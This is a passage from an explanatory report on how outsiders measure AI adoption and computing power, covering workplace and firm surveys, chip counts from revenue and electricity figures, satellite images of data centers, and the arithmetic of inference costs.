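| 100–249 | 1.5% | 9.7% | 33.5% |
| 250 or more | 0.9% | 56.2% | 40.7% |

Weighting the last column by the share of firms gives 23%, and weighting it by employment gives 34%. The 34% is probably too low, because the calculation treats a firm with 250 workers the same as one with 100,000. When Bonney and colleagues weighted each firm by its own employment, they found that the 18% of firms using AI in the winter of 2025–26 employed 32% of workers. If that ratio still holds, the 25% of firms that use AI today employ about 44% of workers.

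Weighting the Census Bureau's data by employment raises its rate of AI use at the end of 2025 from 18% to 32%, which closes only 14 points of the 60-point gap between the surveys. The higher rate, 78%, comes from a Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta survey with 1,032 responses from business executives. Allen considers differences in samples and in what the surveys count to be the most important cause of the gap. The executives chose from a list of seven technologies that included robotics and autonomous vehicles, so a manufacturer with robots but no chatbot could count as a user. Executives may also know more about their firms than whoever fills in the Census Bureau's form, and Allen notes that they may feel pressure to report using AI.

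Survey results about workers are easily mistaken for results about firms. Gallup found that 49% of employees say their organization has integrated AI, but on the same page it describes this as 49% of US organizations. Large organizations have more employees to answer the poll, so the share of organizations that have integrated AI is probably much lower.

### Occasional and daily use

Gallup asks how often people use AI, with answers ranging from "daily" to "never", and counts anyone who uses it at least a few times a year as a user. A person who asked a chatbot for help with three emails last year may therefore count the same as a programmer who uses one all day. The 16% who use AI daily matter more for computing power demand than the 53% who use it at all.

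The two rates also grow at different speeds. Kemp reports in *AI Use at Work Rises* that 45% of employees used AI at least a few times a year in August 2025, and 10% used it daily. Over the following year, the wider group grew by 18% and the daily group by 60%. A forecaster who followed only the headline rate would have missed most of the growth in regular use.

Surveys agree better when they cover similar periods of use. In July 2026 Epoch AI asked employed adults about their AI use in the past week, and 469 of 1,103 (43% before weighting) said they had used it at least partly for work. That share falls between Gallup's figures of 32%, which excludes people who use AI only once a week, and 53%, which includes people who use it a few times a year.

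Surveys can also seem to disagree because their percentages have different bases. Allen cites a survey from December 2025 in which 33% of workers who use generative AI did so daily. In the survey that found 41% of workers use it, 12% of all workers had used it daily in the previous week. That 12% is about 29% of the workers who use it, which is close to 33%.

### AI inside other software, and use that employers miss

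The Economic Innovation Group (EIG, 2026) points out that specialized software may contain machine learning that its users never notice, so they mistakenly answer that they don't use AI. For example, an accountant may not think of software that uses machine learning to flag unusual payments. This software counts as AI under the Census Bureau's definition, whose examples have included machine learning, but it doesn't count in Epoch AI's polling. In the October 2026 wave, *Polling on AI usage* (Epoch AI, 2026) told respondents that "AI service" meant consumer products such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Copilot.

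Epoch AI's narrower definition is better for estimating the use of large language models. A bank that has used machine learning to detect fraud for ten years may answer yes to the Census Bureau, even though its fraud detection adds nothing to the demand for chatbots.

Employers also miss some of their workers' AI use. At the end of 2025, firms that reported using AI employed about 32% of workers, while 41% of workers used generative AI in their jobs. Even if everyone at those firms used it, about another 9% of workers must have used it in jobs elsewhere. Some of them may work for the government or for themselves, since the Census Bureau's survey covers only businesses with employees. But many probably work for firms that answered no, because it is unlikely that everyone at the firms that answered yes uses AI.

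Firms sometimes say they don't use AI even when they know their workers do. Bonney and colleagues found that 18% of firms used AI in a business function, but 23% reported that their workers used it for tasks. An owner whose assistant drafts letters with ChatGPT may not count this as the business using AI.

Allen doubts that unauthorized use is still a major cause of the differences between surveys, because so many executives report that their firms use AI. That argument depends on the 78% figure, which the broad list of technologies probably inflates. Allwork.Space reports that nearly a quarter of the employees in Gallup's survey for the third quarter of 2025 did not know whether their employer had adopted AI.

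### How new wording can look like growth

Until autumn 2025, the Census Bureau asked whether a business had used AI "in producing goods or services". Many businesses that used it only for marketing or bookkeeping presumably answered no. On November 17, 2025, the Bureau began asking about use "in any of its business functions", according to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). The rate moved as follows:

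| Period | Question covers | Firms using AI |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 | Producing goods or services | 4.6% |
| September 2025 | Producing goods or services | 10% |
| November 3–16, 2025 | Any business function | 17.3% |
| September 21 to October 4, 2026 | Any business function | 24.6% |

The first three rates come from EIG, and the last comes from Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. The rate rose by 7.3 percentage points between September and November 2025. Under the old question it had been rising by about four points a year, so real growth over those two months probably accounts for less than one point of the increase. A government shutdown interrupted the survey from October 1 to November 13, so there is no reading from just before the question changed.

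Under the new question alone, the share of firms using AI grew by 42% in 46 weeks, or about 50% a year. Joining the two series would instead show about 2.5-fold growth between September 2025 and early October 2026. If the share grew 2.5-fold again, about 60% of firms would use AI in autumn 2027, but at 50% a year the figure would be 37%.

The change affected some industries much more than others. Allen found that the reported rate rose by 47% in professional services, such as law and consulting, and by 159% in manufacturing. Manufacturers' apparent catch-up in the combined series from November 2025 probably reflects their greater use of AI outside production rather than faster adoption.

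Even the broader question may miss some use. The main European business survey asks whether a firm uses any of eight listed AI technologies for any purpose. On average, the share of European firms that answer yes is five times the share that use AI in production, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026). Applying the European pattern to the 10% of American firms that used AI in production gives about 45%, far above the 17% that the Census Bureau found. The pattern may not hold in the United States. But respondents may also recognize more of what they do as AI when they see a list, and the Bureau's own more detailed questions have produced higher rates.

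The Bureau changed the wording again on October 19, 2026, after an executive order from President Trump. It now asks about "Super Intelligence or SI", formerly called AI, and gives new examples, including SI-powered data analysis. The 25.0% published in December probably comes from this version, so the rise from 24.6% may reflect the new wording rather than growth in use. Sampling error alone could also explain the rise, since 20,000 responses give a margin of about half a percentage point in either direction.

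After the change, 13.9% of businesses said they did not know whether they used AI, up from 10–11% at the end of 2025. IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* (2026) notes that nobody has shown that the new name caused the increase. The true rate of AI use could be anywhere from 25%, if none of the unsure businesses use it, to 39%, if all of them do.

Other pollsters have changed their questions too. Gallup added a "don't know" option to its question about employers in the third quarter of 2025, so earlier answers to that question are not comparable with later ones. McKinsey used to count organizations that had "adopted" AI in at least one function, and in 2025 began counting those that use it regularly. Its figure was 78% in the last survey under the old definition and 88% in the first under the new one. Since October 2026, Epoch AI has asked about the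 "past 7 days" instead of the "past week", which some people may have taken to mean since Monday.

### What surveys can and can't measure

Only surveys can count the people and firms that don't use AI and find out why. The Census Bureau added a question about reasons for not using AI in November 2025. Surveys also cover all of a person's AI use, whichever company provides it, and can connect it to that person's job. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) measured use by occupation and task in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* and found that scores of how exposed a task is to AI only partly explain how much workers use AI for it. A forecaster who assumes that use will follow these scores could be badly wrong about particular occupations.

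People can also report what AI replaced, which chat logs rarely show. In July 2026, Epoch AI found that one in five workers had AI doing all or nearly all of a task that they or their team used to give to a coworker or contractor. The most common such task was data analysis, reported by 7.1% of workers.

Surveys also capture the use of small providers that publish nothing. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) reports, citing Epoch AI's March polling, that fewer than 6% of consumers who use AI use open-source models. But a national sample contains few users of any one small provider. With about 1,000 AI users in the sample, a service that 1% of them use has ten respondents. Epoch AI's formula for 90% intervals then gives a range from 0.6% to 1.7%, and weighting would widen it.

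Careless answers particularly distort estimates for small services. If one respondent in a hundred ticked every box, a service with no real users would appear to be used by 1% of the population. Epoch AI therefore includes an invented service in its list, and Ipsos removes anyone who selects it.

Surveys are poor at measuring how much computing people use. Epoch AI's scale for days of use now stops at "5 or more days", so a person who asks one short question every weekday gives the same answer as a programmer who runs several agents around the clock. Asking about hours is not much better. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries and found that 69% of firms used AI, but that executives themselves used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. Those hours can't be converted into tokens, because agents use far more tokens per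 hour than chatbots do.

Spending is also hard to measure with surveys, because most employees don't know what their employer pays, and executives tend to answer in broad ranges. In McKinsey's survey, 28% of participants said their organization spends more than 10% of its information and communication technology budget on AI. To turn that into dollars, a forecaster would need to know the size of each budget and how far above 10% the share was.

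## Computing power from chip sales, electricity and satellite images

Analysts use data about hardware to estimate how much computing power people's requests need, because survey answers can't show this. The data come from chip makers' accounts, electricity figures, cloud bills and pictures of data centers.

### From Nvidia's revenue to a number of chips

Nvidia, the largest seller of AI chips, seldom says how many it has sold, but it reports its revenue every quarter. Epoch AI converts that revenue into chips with this formula:

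units = Nvidia compute revenue × share of the chip type ÷ average price

Compute revenue is the part of Nvidia's data center sales that doesn't come from networking equipment. It was $102.3 billion in the fiscal year from February 2024 to January 2025. About 80% came from the Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and the H200, a version with more memory. Epoch AI puts the average price of a Hopper chip in 2024 at $25,000 to $32,000, with a central value of about $28,200. The calculation is then:

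$102.3 billion × 0.80 ÷ $28,200 ≈ 2.9 million Hopper chips

The table adds Nvidia's other main chips of that year.

| Chip type | Revenue | Average price | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (H100 and H200) | $81.8 billion | $28,200 | 2.90 million | 2.90 million |
| H20, a slower Hopper chip for China | $13.3 billion | $12,200 | 1.09 million | 0.16 million |
| Blackwell, the next generation | $11.0 billion | $37,200 | 0.30 million | 0.75 million |

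The H20 made up a quarter of these chips but only 4% of their computing power, while Blackwell made up 7% of the chips and a fifth of the computing power. An error in the mix of chips can therefore affect an estimate of computing power as much as an error in the total number of chips.

These counts are probably several percent too high. The revenues in the table add up to 104% of the total, because the 80% is a rounded average for 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI avoids this by setting the shares quarter by quarter, mostly from what Nvidia's executives tell investors. It also subtracts 1–5% of compute revenue for software and cloud services.

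The price per chip is the least certain input. A price of $25,000 implies that Nvidia sold about 3.3 million Hopper chips that year, while $32,000 implies about 2.6 million. Press and analyst reports put the price of an H100 between $20,000 and $40,000, partly because some gave the price of a chip alone and others the price of a complete server divided by its eight chips. One estimate put the price of such a server 38% above that of the chips inside it. Nvidia sells some complete servers itself, so Epoch AI set its price range slightly above the reported price of the chip. Epoch AI also took into account unit totals that Nvidia disclosed in late 2025.

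### Weaker evidence for other designers

Google designs its own AI chips, called TPUs, and pays Broadcom to arrange their production. Broadcom doesn't publish what Google pays, so Epoch AI estimates it from Broadcom's total AI chip revenue, which was about $20 billion in 2025. Around 65% of that, or $13 billion, came from chips Broadcom makes to other companies' designs, and Google probably accounted for about 90% of this, or $12 billion.

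Nobody publishes the price of a TPU either, so Epoch AI estimates it by adding up the cost of parts and manufacture and dividing by one minus Broadcom's profit margin. Epoch AI puts that margin between 50% and 65%, so a chip that costs $1,000 to make would sell for between $2,000 and nearly $2,900. The mix of TPU models affects the estimated number of chips even more. Google's $12 billion would have bought about 2.9 million TPUv6e chips at $4,100 each, or one million TPUv7 chips at $12,000. Epoch AI's estimate of the mix relies heavily on conversations with experts and analysts.

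Amazon's Trainium chips are even harder to count, because Amazon designs them and publishes no regular revenue figure for them. Epoch AI counted about 1.03 million Trainium2 chips at two large sites in Indiana and Mississippi at the end of 2025. It assumed that these sites held 70–85% of the Trainium2 chips Anthropic used, and that Anthropic used 60–90% of all Trainium2 chips. The world total is about 1.35 million using the high ends of both ranges and about 2.5 million using the low ends. Epoch AI first published an estimate of 2.5 million, and in February 2026 Amazon put the number at 1.4 million.

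The evidence on smaller chip designers varies. AMD said its AI chips brought in more than $5 billion in 2024, but it usually reports their revenue together with that of its server processors. The US Commerce Department estimated Huawei's 2025 production at 200,000 chips, while the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated it at about 800,000. Cambricon, a much smaller Chinese designer, states in its annual report that it sold 117,436 chips in 2025, so Epoch AI only had to subtract about 7,000 small chips meant for other devices.

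Epoch AI says that most of the 90% intervals in the sales data extend a factor of about 1.5 on either side of the central estimate. It is most confident in its Nvidia figures.

### Who owns the chips, and when they start work

Epoch AI estimates who owns the chips by dividing each designer's sales among customers, using company disclosures, analysts' estimates and press reports of large purchases. Nvidia and other sellers record revenue when they deliver to their immediate customer, which may be a firm that assembles servers, so some chips in the figures have not yet reached their final owner.

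Overlapping ranges in the ownership data are easy to misread. Suppose Nvidia has sold between 10 and 14 million chips, and one company bought 20% of them and another bought 15%. The larger buyer then has 2.0 to 2.8 million chips and the smaller one has 1.5 to 2.1 million. The ranges overlap, but the larger buyer has more chips whatever the total is.

Chips also take time to deploy after they are sold. Chip designers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. About 16 million of these were operating by then if deployment takes one quarter, and about 12 million if it takes two.

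Epoch AI published its figure of 20 million in May 2026, but the figure is for the end of 2025. Dean projected 18 million for that date, about 10% below the number sold and 12% above the number operating after a one-quarter lag. The world's stock was therefore not behind the forecast, although it would appear to be if the 20 million were compared with Dean's projection for May 2026.

There is little direct evidence on the lag. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and by the end of that year it had cut this to weeks. Epoch AI notes that overheating in early Blackwell servers delayed many installations for months in early 2025. An estimate that assumed the usual lag would therefore have overstated working capacity at that time.

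Applying one lag to every chip can also understate capacity. Suppose designers had sold a total of 6 million chips by a year ago and have sold 18 million by now. If buyers install a third of the chips at once and the rest after a year, 10 million are now working, of which 6 million were installed at once and 4 million after a year. An analyst who applied the typical one-year delay to every chip would count only 6 million.

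### OpenAI at the end of 2025, by two routes

OpenAI rents nearly all its chips, so the number it uses can be estimated from its electrical capacity and cloud bill, but not from sales and ownership data.

In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, Friar (2026) described the rise in OpenAI's capacity from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to about 1.9 in 2025 as 9.5-fold growth. That is more precise than the figures allow. If OpenAI rounded both figures to the nearest 0.1 gigawatts, capacity could have grown anywhere from 7.4-fold to 13-fold.

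Epoch AI converts the 1.9 gigawatts into chips in three steps:

1. It decides what the figure measures. It gives a 90% probability to IT power and 10% to facility power, in which case the computing equipment drew 1.1 to 1.7 times less. After allowing for rounding and for errors in OpenAI's own total, its central value is 1.95 gigawatts of IT power.
2. It divides the power among chip types. OpenAI mostly rents Nvidia chips on contracts lasting several years, so Epoch AI assumes that each year's new capacity had the same mix as Nvidia's sales, shifted by a lag of half a quarter to two quarters. If Nvidia sold equal numbers of 1,500-watt and 1,000-watt chips, 60 of every 100 new megawatts would go to the 1,500-watt chips.
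3. It divides each chip type's power by the watts per chip. An H100 with its share of the server and other computing equipment draws about 1,450 watts. A Blackwell chip in Nvidia's GB200 server draws about 2,090 watts and counts as 2.53 H100s.

The result is 1.74 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million. A simple check gives a similar range. If all 1.9 gigawatts had gone to H100s, OpenAI would have had about 1.3 million H100-equivalents, and if all of it had gone to GB200s, 2.3 million. If the 1.9 gigawatts were facility power, the model would give just over 1 million. Epoch AI found that surprisingly low, which is one reason it prefers to read the figure as IT power.

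The spending route starts from press reports that OpenAI spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. An annual total describes the average for the year, but the electricity figure describes the end of it. If spending grew at a steady percentage rate, it was running at about $24.4 billion a year by the end of December 2025. Epoch AI's result then implies a price of around $1.70 for one H100-equivalent for an hour:

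$24.4 billion ÷ ($1.70 × 8,760 hours) ≈ 1.64 million H100-equivalents

Dividing the $16.3 billion by the same price would give only 1.09 million chips, which is a third too low because OpenAI had far more chips in December than in January.

| Date | Electricity route (90% interval) | Spending route (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 384,000 (276,000–485,000) | 506,000 (297,000–773,000) |
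| End of 2025 | 1.74 million (1.25–2.19 million) | 1.64 million (1.14–2.41 million) |
| Growth during 2025 | 4.5-fold | 3.2-fold |

The two routes differ by only 6% for the end of 2025, though with intervals this wide, some of that agreement is luck. For the end of 2024, the spending route gives a third more than the electricity route, but the intervals still overlap. The weak point is probably the estimate of OpenAI's spending in December 2024, which depends on how spending grew between the two annual totals. If most of the growth came late in 2025, spending in December 2024 was lower than a steady growth rate implies. Epoch AI relies on the electricity route, which doesn't need an assumption about spending growth.

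The disagreement over 2024 affects forecasts because it gives the two estimates different growth rates. If each estimate continues to grow at its own rate for another year, OpenAI would have 7.9 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026 based on electricity and 5.3 million based on spending. The gap between the estimates would widen from 6% to almost 50%.

The agreement for 2025 also doesn't show that the estimates are complete, because both routes probably leave out the computers on which Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own customers. Epoch AI estimates that these computers could add as much as about 25% to the total.

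Estimating computing power from spending has become less reliable since then because rental prices have changed so much. SpaceX agreed to rent 110,000 chips, or about 280,000 H100-equivalents, to Google for $920 million a month from October 2026. That is about $4.50 per H100-equivalent per hour, compared with $1.30 to $1.60 for three-year rentals in August 2025. An analyst who divided Google's payments by the 2025 price would get about three times the true capacity.

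### Where judgment takes over

For Google DeepMind, the number of chips is easier to estimate than the laboratory's share of them. Epoch AI estimates that Google owned 4.98 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, of which about 69%, or 3.42 million, were running. Google's finance chief said that around half of its AI computing power went to its cloud business in 2025. But that business also runs DeepMind's Gemini models for companies, so Epoch AI needs two more shares:

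DeepMind's share = 0.50 × 35% of the cloud half + 0.50 × 57% of the other half = 46%

This gives an estimate of 1.58 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval of 1.01 to 2.55 million. The 50% comes from Google, which didn't say whether it measured money, electricity or computing power. The 35% and the 57% are largely guesses. Epoch AI chose the 35% because Google seems to sell less AI to businesses than Anthropic or OpenAI, and neither of those two companies used much more than a million H100-equivalents for inference.

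The 57% figure has weaker support. Alphabet's accounts show that it spent $16.8 billion in 2025 on "Alphabet-level activities", mostly AI research, which is close to OpenAI's $19 billion for research and development. But the accounts don't show how much of this paid for computing. SemiAnalysis estimated that training at DeepMind took about 40% of Google's capacity. Adding the computing used to answer consumers' questions could bring DeepMind's share above half and leave almost nothing for Google's advertising systems. The 40% estimate is therefore hard to reconcile with what Google's finance chief said.

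If DeepMind had 20% of the cloud half and 40% of the other half, it used about 1 million H100-equivalents. If it had 60% and 80% of them, respectively, it used 2.4 million. The evidence therefore doesn't show whether DeepMind had more computing power than OpenAI.

The estimate for Anthropic starts from the 1.4 gigawatts in OpenAI's leaked memo. According to Quartz (2026), OpenAI sent the memo in April 2026 to argue that its computing power gave it a structural lead. In *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*, the newsletter writer taekim describes the Anthropic numbers as OpenAI's estimates.

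Epoch AI assumes that about 52% of Anthropic's electricity powered Trainium2 chips, which provide about 754 H100-equivalents per megawatt, and that the rest powered Nvidia chips and TPUs, which provide about 977. The weighted average is about 865 per megawatt, which gives an estimate of 1.19 million H100-equivalents, with an interval of 0.84 to 1.72 million. Raising the Trainium2 share from 20% to 80% lowers the estimate by only 15%.

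Anthropic's reported cloud spending of $6.8 billion for 2025 suggests a lower number. If spending grew steadily from $2.5 billion in 2024, it reached a rate of about $10.8 billion a year by the end of 2025. At the $1.70 an hour implied for OpenAI, that would pay for about 720,000 H100-equivalents. To have 1.19 million, Anthropic must have paid only about $1.03 an hour for each. A surge in spending at the end of 2025 can explain little of this gap, because Anthropic reportedly spent only about $3 billion in the first quarter of 2026, or $12 billion annualized. Cheaper chips are a better explanation, since Trainium chips and TPUs cost less than Nvidia's.

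The buildings set a lower limit on Anthropic's total. Epoch AI estimates that the Indiana site held about 470,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and the Mississippi site about 200,000. Anthropic was almost certainly the main user of the first and probably of the second, and it also rented many Nvidia chips and TPUs elsewhere. If the total were as low as 720,000, those other chips could account for little of it. The evidence as a whole best fits a figure in the lower half of Epoch AI's interval.

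| Developer | H100-equivalents, end of 2025 | 90% interval | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Its own electricity figures |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google's chips and a guessed share |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | A competitor's memo |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta's chips and a guessed share |
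| SpaceXAI | 0.64 million | 0.59–0.79 million | Company statements about two sites |

SpaceXAI has the narrowest interval because it used nearly all the chips at two large sites near Memphis, and the company has published the chip counts. Meta's laboratory has the widest interval relative to its central estimate. Meta also uses its chips to choose which posts and advertisements people see, and Epoch AI calls its own estimate of how Meta divides its chips between the two uses "pretty rough".

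### A minority of the world's capacity

The five estimates add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. If the deployment lag was one quarter, 16 million were operating at the end of 2025, and the five estimates cover 38% of them. Even with DeepMind and Meta at the tops of their intervals, the share would be 49%.

A longer lag brings the five developers' share close to half. With a lag of two quarters, the world had only 12 million H100-equivalents in operation, and 6.1 million would be 51% of that. But fewer of Google's and Meta's own chips would also have been running, which lowers the five developers' total to about 5.7 million, or 47%. Epoch AI's conclusion that the five probably had less than half of the world's capacity therefore holds under either lag, though only narrowly under the longer one.

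Much of the rest probably went to cloud companies' customers, smaller developers, people running open models, and systems that recommend content or generate video. A forecaster who assumed that every AI chip was training or running a leading developer's models would therefore have overstated those developers' computing power at least twofold.

This share is probably growing. OpenAI and Anthropic together had about 18% of operating capacity at the end of 2025. During that year, OpenAI's capacity grew fourfold and the world's threefold. If the two companies' combined capacity grows fourfold a year and the world's continues to triple, their share will double in about two and a half years. After that, they could grow much faster than total chip production for only a few more years.

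### Satellite images and permits

Large data centers are hard to hide because their chips need so much cooling, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. Epoch AI searches satellite images for cooling units with fans on or beside the buildings, rows of backup diesel generators, and an electrical substation. Images taken months apart show when builders cleared the land, finished the roofs and installed the cooling.

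The number and size of the fans give an estimate of how much heat each cooling unit can remove. Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so the cooling capacity gives the power:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from lights and power supplies. A Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. Epoch AI's model converts these figures to a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit lists the towers' water flow as 144,480 gallons per minute, which converts to about 212 megawatts by the industry's standard ratios.

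The next step, from power to chips, relies more on assumptions. When Epoch AI doesn't know which chips a building holds, it assumes that they match what the owner was buying one quarter before the building opened. On this basis, Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates 199,000 H100-equivalents on 237 megawatts of IT power, and projects 904,000 on 395 megawatts by the third quarter of 2028. IT power would rise 1.7-fold and computing power 4.5-fold, so most of the projected growth in computing power comes from an assumption about future chips, which satellite images can't confirm. *Google Omaha* also labels Google DeepMind's use of the site "speculative".

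Permits can show what a company plans to build. In the United States, backup generators normally need an air-quality permit, which lists their number and power. Companies often install enough generators to run the whole site, but some of the largest AI sites have much less backup power. Plans also change. Microsoft paused the second phase of its Fairwater site in Wisconsin in January 2025, so permits alone would have given too early a completion date.

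Several sources together give a better estimate than any one alone. For the Stargate site in Abilene, Epoch AI had six estimates of facility power, ranging from 139 to 190 megawatts per building, and chose 147.

Epoch AI compared its cooling model with other estimates of the same sites where it could, and the model's values were between 77% and 118% of the others. It had adjusted the model using some of those comparisons, so errors at new sites may be larger. It estimates that 80% of its figures for IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

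Mistaking the type of equipment can cause a much larger error. Epoch AI first mistook the air-cooled units at Fairwater for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts for a building far too small to use that much power. The model doesn't cover Amazon's standard buildings because they have no obvious fans outside, although a single building can hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips. Images are therefore least useful for Amazon, which also discloses the least about its chips in its accounts.

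Outsiders can check Epoch AI's arithmetic more easily than its interpretation of satellite images. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that Epoch AI publishes its method but doesn't explain in detail how to analyze the images. SemiAnalysis has a similar model and sells access to it.

The image data also overlap with the ownership data. Epoch AI bases its count of xAI's chips on its study of xAI's data centers, and its count of Amazon's chips partly on its study of Amazon's data centers, so agreement between the datasets on those companies is not independent confirmation.

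### Memory and packaging as a ceiling

Chip makers can't sell more AI chips than their suppliers have parts for. Epoch AI uses this limit to check its sales estimates for Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD. It multiplies the number of chips by the amount of high-bandwidth memory, advanced packaging and silicon wafers each one needs, and compares the result with world supply. It assumes manufacturers used the memory and packaging about eight weeks before the sale. It also counts chips that used parts but produced no revenue, such as 600,000 to 700,000 H20s that Nvidia couldn't sell after the United States restricted exports in April 2025.

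Most of the evidence on packaging concerns TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures most advanced chips. Analysts put its packaging capacity at 35,000 to 40,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 and 65,000 to 75,000 a year later. If capacity grew steadily between those dates, TSMC could package chips on about 645,000 wafers in 2025. Epoch AI calculates that Nvidia's chips needed about 377,000 of them, and that the four designers together used 87% of the total. They also used about 90% of the year's $35 billion supply of high-bandwidth memory.

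These percentages limit how much the estimates could understate sales. If the four designers had made over 15% more chips than estimated, in the same mix, they would have needed more packaging than TSMC could provide, and 11% more would have used up the memory supply. The percentages are much less useful for ruling out overestimates, because other buyers could have used the remaining parts. Silicon wafers provide no useful limit, since the four designers used only about 10% of the advanced ones.

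The supply figures are also estimates, and the check works better for a year than for a quarter. Epoch AI estimated that the four designers used 99% of packaging capacity in the first quarter of 2025, so a small error in timing would push them above 100%. For the whole year, its model gives almost no chance that they needed more packaging than existed, and about a 5% chance that they needed more memory than existed.

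Parts that the estimates don't account for can also be informative. In the last quarter of 2024, the four designers accounted for only 64% of the memory supply, leaving 36% unexplained. Chinese companies were reportedly stockpiling memory at the time, before American export controls took effect at the end of December. The unexplained share fell to 15% in the next quarter.

Other analysts' estimates are mostly close to Epoch AI's. The bank JP Morgan estimated that Nvidia used 192,000 packaging wafers in 2024, and Epoch AI estimated 187,000. The gap is wider for Google's chips, called TPUs, in 2025, for which JP Morgan estimated 96,000 wafers and Epoch AI estimated 81,000. JP Morgan's figure covers all of Broadcom's orders and may include chips for other customers, but a larger gap is also to be expected because the evidence on TPUs is weaker.

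### What a list of known systems leaves out

Another approach is to list every publicly described AI supercomputer. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) used company announcements, existing rankings and web searches to list 500 systems from 2019 to early 2025. They compared their totals with estimates of chip production and found that the list probably covered 10–20% of the world's capacity.

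The list included 20–37% of Nvidia's H100s, about 12% of its A100s (the generation before Hopper), less than 4% of Google's TPUs and about 2% of the chips Nvidia designed for China. It included 43% of Meta's capacity, 20% of Microsoft's and 10% of Amazon's.

Pilz and colleagues give several reasons why their data is incomplete. Companies may keep their systems secret from competitors, or announce only the largest. Web searches miss reports in languages other than English and Chinese. Chinese owners may also want to avoid attention from American regulators, even if they imported their chips legally.

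Estimating a world total from this list requires multiplying its capacity by five to ten, so the result is uncertain by a factor of two before any other error. The shares by country are also doubtful. The United States had about 75% of the listed capacity and China 15%, and Pilz and colleagues consider this distribution broadly representative. But the list omitted nearly all the chips made for China and nearly all of Google's TPUs, and these gaps distort the shares in opposite directions by unknown amounts.

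The list is more useful for following the largest systems, which companies are more likely to announce. It contained a matching system for about half of the 25 largest known training runs. The finding that the performance of leading systems doubled every nine months requires good coverage of those systems, but not of the world's whole stock.

### Rated and achieved speed

All these estimates use H100-equivalents, which Epoch AI calls an imperfect proxy because they are based on chips' rated speeds. Chips never sustain those speeds, and how close they come depends on the software and the task. Dean, for example, assumed 35% of the rated speed for training and 10% for serving users. On those assumptions, a chip would perform 3.5 times as many operations in training as in serving users, but would count as the same number of H100-equivalents.

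Differences in software can make a chip less useful than one with a lower rated speed. Pilz and colleagues report that SemiAnalysis judged AMD's MI300X less useful than the H100 for large-scale training, even though the MI300X has a higher rated speed.

H100-equivalents are most misleading for inference, where a chip often waits for data from its memory. Pilz and colleagues give the example of the H20, which has about one-seventh of the H100's rated speed but fast memory, and performs about as well as the H100 on some inference work. Nvidia sold roughly 1.1 million H20s in the year to January 2025, which count as only 160,000 H100-equivalents. For that kind of inference work, this understates what their Chinese owners can serve by a factor of about seven. Pilz and colleagues therefore recommend comparing chips by operations per second for training, and by the bytes per second their memory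 can deliver for inference.

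## Engineering models of cost and energy

Memory speed matters for inference because a chip has to load the model's parameters from memory each time it generates a token. Outsiders can combine this with the price of renting a chip to estimate what an answer costs to produce, and can use similar arithmetic to estimate the electricity it uses.

### Reading the prompt and writing the answer

A model handles a request in two stages, prefill and decoding. During prefill, it processes the prompt. All of the prompt's tokens are available from the start, so the chip can work on them together. During decoding, the model writes the answer one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it.

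Each token needs about two arithmetic operations per parameter in both prefill and decoding. During prefill, the chip loads a parameter once and uses it for thousands of tokens, so its arithmetic speed limits how fast it can process them. During decoding for a single user, the chip must load every parameter to produce one token, so its arithmetic units spend most of their time waiting for memory.

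Providers reduce this waste by batching, which means writing answers for many users at once with the same loaded parameters. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, gives two formulas for the simplest case of one chip and short conversations:

time per token = the larger of (bytes of parameters ÷ memory speed) and (2 × parameters × batch size ÷ arithmetic speed)

chip time per token = time per token ÷ batch size

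The batch size is the number of requests the chip handles together. The chip can load data and calculate at the same time, so only the larger term counts.

The table applies these formulas to a model with 70 billion parameters of one byte each. The model runs on an H100 that rents for $2 an hour, loads 3.3 trillion bytes per second and performs 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second.

| Batch size | Time per token | Tokens per second for each user | Cost per million tokens |
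|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 milliseconds | 47 | $11.80 |
| 10 | 21 milliseconds | 47 | $1.18 |
| 100 | 21 milliseconds | 47 | $0.12 |
| 303 | 21 milliseconds | 47 | $0.04 |
| 606 | 42 milliseconds | 24 | $0.04 |

Up to a batch size of about 300, adding users lowers the cost per token without slowing anyone's answer. Beyond that, the speed of arithmetic becomes the limit, so answers slow down and the cost per token stops falling. A provider with few customers can't fill its batches and pays far more per token to run the same model.

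Measured savings are smaller than the formula allows. *Beyond Per-Token Pricing* (2026) cites an experiment in which raising the number of simultaneous requests from 8 to 48 cut costs 2.6-fold, whereas the formula allows a sixfold cut. In the paper's own measurements, costs changed most steeply at even lighter loads.

### From chip-hours to dollars per million tokens

The same calculation works for a group of chips if an analyst knows how many tokens they produce together:

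cost per million tokens = chips × price per chip-hour × 1,000,000 ÷ (tokens per second × 3,600)

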